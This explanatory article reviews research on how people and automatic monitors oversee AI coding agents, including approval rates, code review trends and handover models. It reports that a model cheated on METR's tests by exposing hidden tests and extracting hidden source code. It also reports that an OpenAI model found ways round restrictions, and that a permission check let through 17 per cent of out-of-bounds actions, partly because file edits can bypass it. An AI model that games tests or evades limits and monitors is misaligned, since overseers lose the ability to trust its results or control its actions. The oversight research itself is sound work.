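METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

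The time horizon then depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts. For example, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 4 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 4 of 7 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
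| Counts as success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | not given |

In the example, changing the rule moves the model from below the 50 per cent line to above it. Discarding the attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks in METR's tests. METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

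METR could produce the lower figure only because it checked how the model had reached its answers. A developer who checks only whether the tests pass is in effect using the most generous scoring rule.

### Approving each action

A person can oversee an agent by approving each action, watching and interrupting, or reviewing the finished work. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

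That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object when a question seems worth their time. But many have stopped reviewing individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action.

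| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89 per cent. People's catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Researchers who studied radar operators found a similar decline.

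The table also shows that a person would add little to the machine's check. The machine missed 116 commands. People should have caught about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, but they caught 6. Requiring both to approve would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer working with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to justify making the automatic check the default for most of its individual and team subscribers, which it did in August 2026. The article gives totals but doesn't list the commands, so readers have to accept the company's judgement that the commands were clearly dangerous.

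### What changes with experience

Regular users tend to shift from approving each step to interrupting the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it at least 750 times. The researchers interpret this as a gradual build-up of trust, but note that some users may have been changing a default setting they never liked.

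The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them stepping in when something looks unusual. This could be a better use of attention than approving every command, but the higher rate could also mean that they give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often. The rates don't show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed, and an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

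### A machine that approves a machine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automatic check works. Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip it. All others first go through a fast filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case more carefully before deciding.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. When the check blocks an action, it sends the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and alerts the user.

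This makes false alarms much less disruptive than in a control room. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, or about 40. After each of these, the agent normally had to retry once, and nobody had to go and investigate.

More worryingly, the check let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Usually the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits can bypass the check.

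Employees had refused some of those 52 actions, so people catch some things that the check misses. Anthropic says the check is better than no protection but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. The company still recommends human review where a mistake could damage important systems.

### Twice the code and half the scrutiny

Reviewing finished work should suit people better, since nobody has to react within seconds. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI in a year.

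The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Only part of that increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they adopted the tools, and with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

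The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Like Waymo's agents in the blackout, the reviewers received more work than they could handle in the usual way. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

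Applying those percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 gives a rough picture of the change in human review:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more and writing more comments in total, but the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so we can't tell from these figures how many had stopped reading the changes.

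Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, less human review could even make these measures look better for a while.

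The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains in output were probably larger than most companies can expect.

Public software projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already low, at about 50 per cent, before agents arrived.

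*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. Some maintainers may read code without recording a review, so the true share without human review is probably lower.

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of survey respondents used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. These respondents still had trouble with the volume of review work, although heavy volume may have been why they adopted AI.

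### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

A shortage of time could explain all the problems described so far. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. The paper extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to software that can act faster than anyone can read its records.

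Their evidence includes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. These findings support the claim that people take shortcuts when they check AI.

The evidence offered for lasting harm to skills comes from studies of long-term AI use in other kinds of work, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is a different job from supervising an agent. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to measure how well reviewers find faults without help, have some of them supervise agents for several months, and then measure all of them again. Anthropic's testers got worse within a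 single session, which fits boredom or habit better than a loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues then suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. Each step is plausible, and there is evidence that people prefer models that agree with them, but nobody has shown the full loop operating in a deployed agent.

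Their remedies don't depend on the loop being real. Some are familiar from earlier research on automation, such as deciding before seeing the machine's answer and regularly working without the machine. An employer could also rotate reviewers between tasks, or plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers a break when they miss them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which a manager could misuse to judge performance.

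Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is still in progress. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

### When to take back control

If people can't check everything, they need a way to decide when checking matters most. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. It starts from the idea that agents' errors tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands something may build its next steps on the mistake.

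Yan and colleagues looked for this in records of real coding sessions. In one session, the agent tried to open a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found where it was. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already looked at code containing that step. Across 78 sessions set aside for testing, a model that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than one that did not. Those sessions contained only 52 errors, and the researchers describe the labels as provisional.

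In their control model, the error rate has a constant part and a part that each error adds, which fades with time. A simplified version is

error rate = m + (1 − c) × h,

where m is the background rate, h is the lingering effect of recent errors and c is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. As an invented example, let m be 0.5 errors an hour, and let each error add 2 an hour at first, an effect that halves every 15 minutes. Without checking, the rate jumps to 2.5 an hour after an error and is back to about 0.6 an hour later. A person who checks with an effort of 0.75 limits the jump to 1.0. Checking is therefore most valuable just after something has gone wrong.

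The model also tracks the quality of the project and whether the agent or a person is in charge. The agent costs less to run than the person but makes more errors. The person's cost rises at an increasing rate as checking becomes more thorough. Each handover also has a cost, which discourages constant switching. The controller chooses what work to do and how thoroughly to check while the person is in charge. In either mode, it also chooses how urgently to hand over.

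Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these choices in a simulation. Higher scores are better, and only the differences between them matter.

| Policy | Agent in charge at the start | Person in charge at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program with a fading memory of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Trained program without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in charge | −98.1 | |
| Person always in charge | | −96.0 |

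Switching did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout, except that when the person started, only the program with the memory beat the person. The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumed effect of past errors. When the agent started, the person was in charge for 46 per cent of the time in the standard case, but for 1 per cent if that effect was halved and 74 per cent if it was raised by half. A company would have to measure the effect in its own agents before the model would be of much use.

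Yan and colleagues have not tested the controller on a real agent. They assume that checking reduces later errors and that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, although an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for hours. They leave out emergency stops because their controller sets only the probability of a handover and can't guarantee one at a given moment. They also assume that the person checks equally well however long the job lasts, which Mitchell and colleagues dispute.

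### Watching the whole run

AI companies now combine automatic monitoring with a person who can stop the work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI arrived at one such arrangement. The company had given some staff a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI paused access because its tests before release had not revealed the problem.

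OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is evading a limit. Approving actions one by one would not have been enough, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would have refused. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

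The person in this arrangement no longer watches every step or approves every command, but depends on the monitor to alert them. A pause gives them time to investigate, as a stopped loom does for a weaver. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which can also make a monitor miss more problems.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. Its account gives no detection rate, number of replays or false-alarm rate, so readers must rely on OpenAI's own assessment. The account also covers only one model, used internally. Richard, Frase and colleagues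 (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes that same month.

Outside evaluators can only partly fill the gap. METR saw information about OpenAI's internal incidents and was reassured that the company's monitoring had found them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It says nobody could rule that out without deep access to the company's internal systems.
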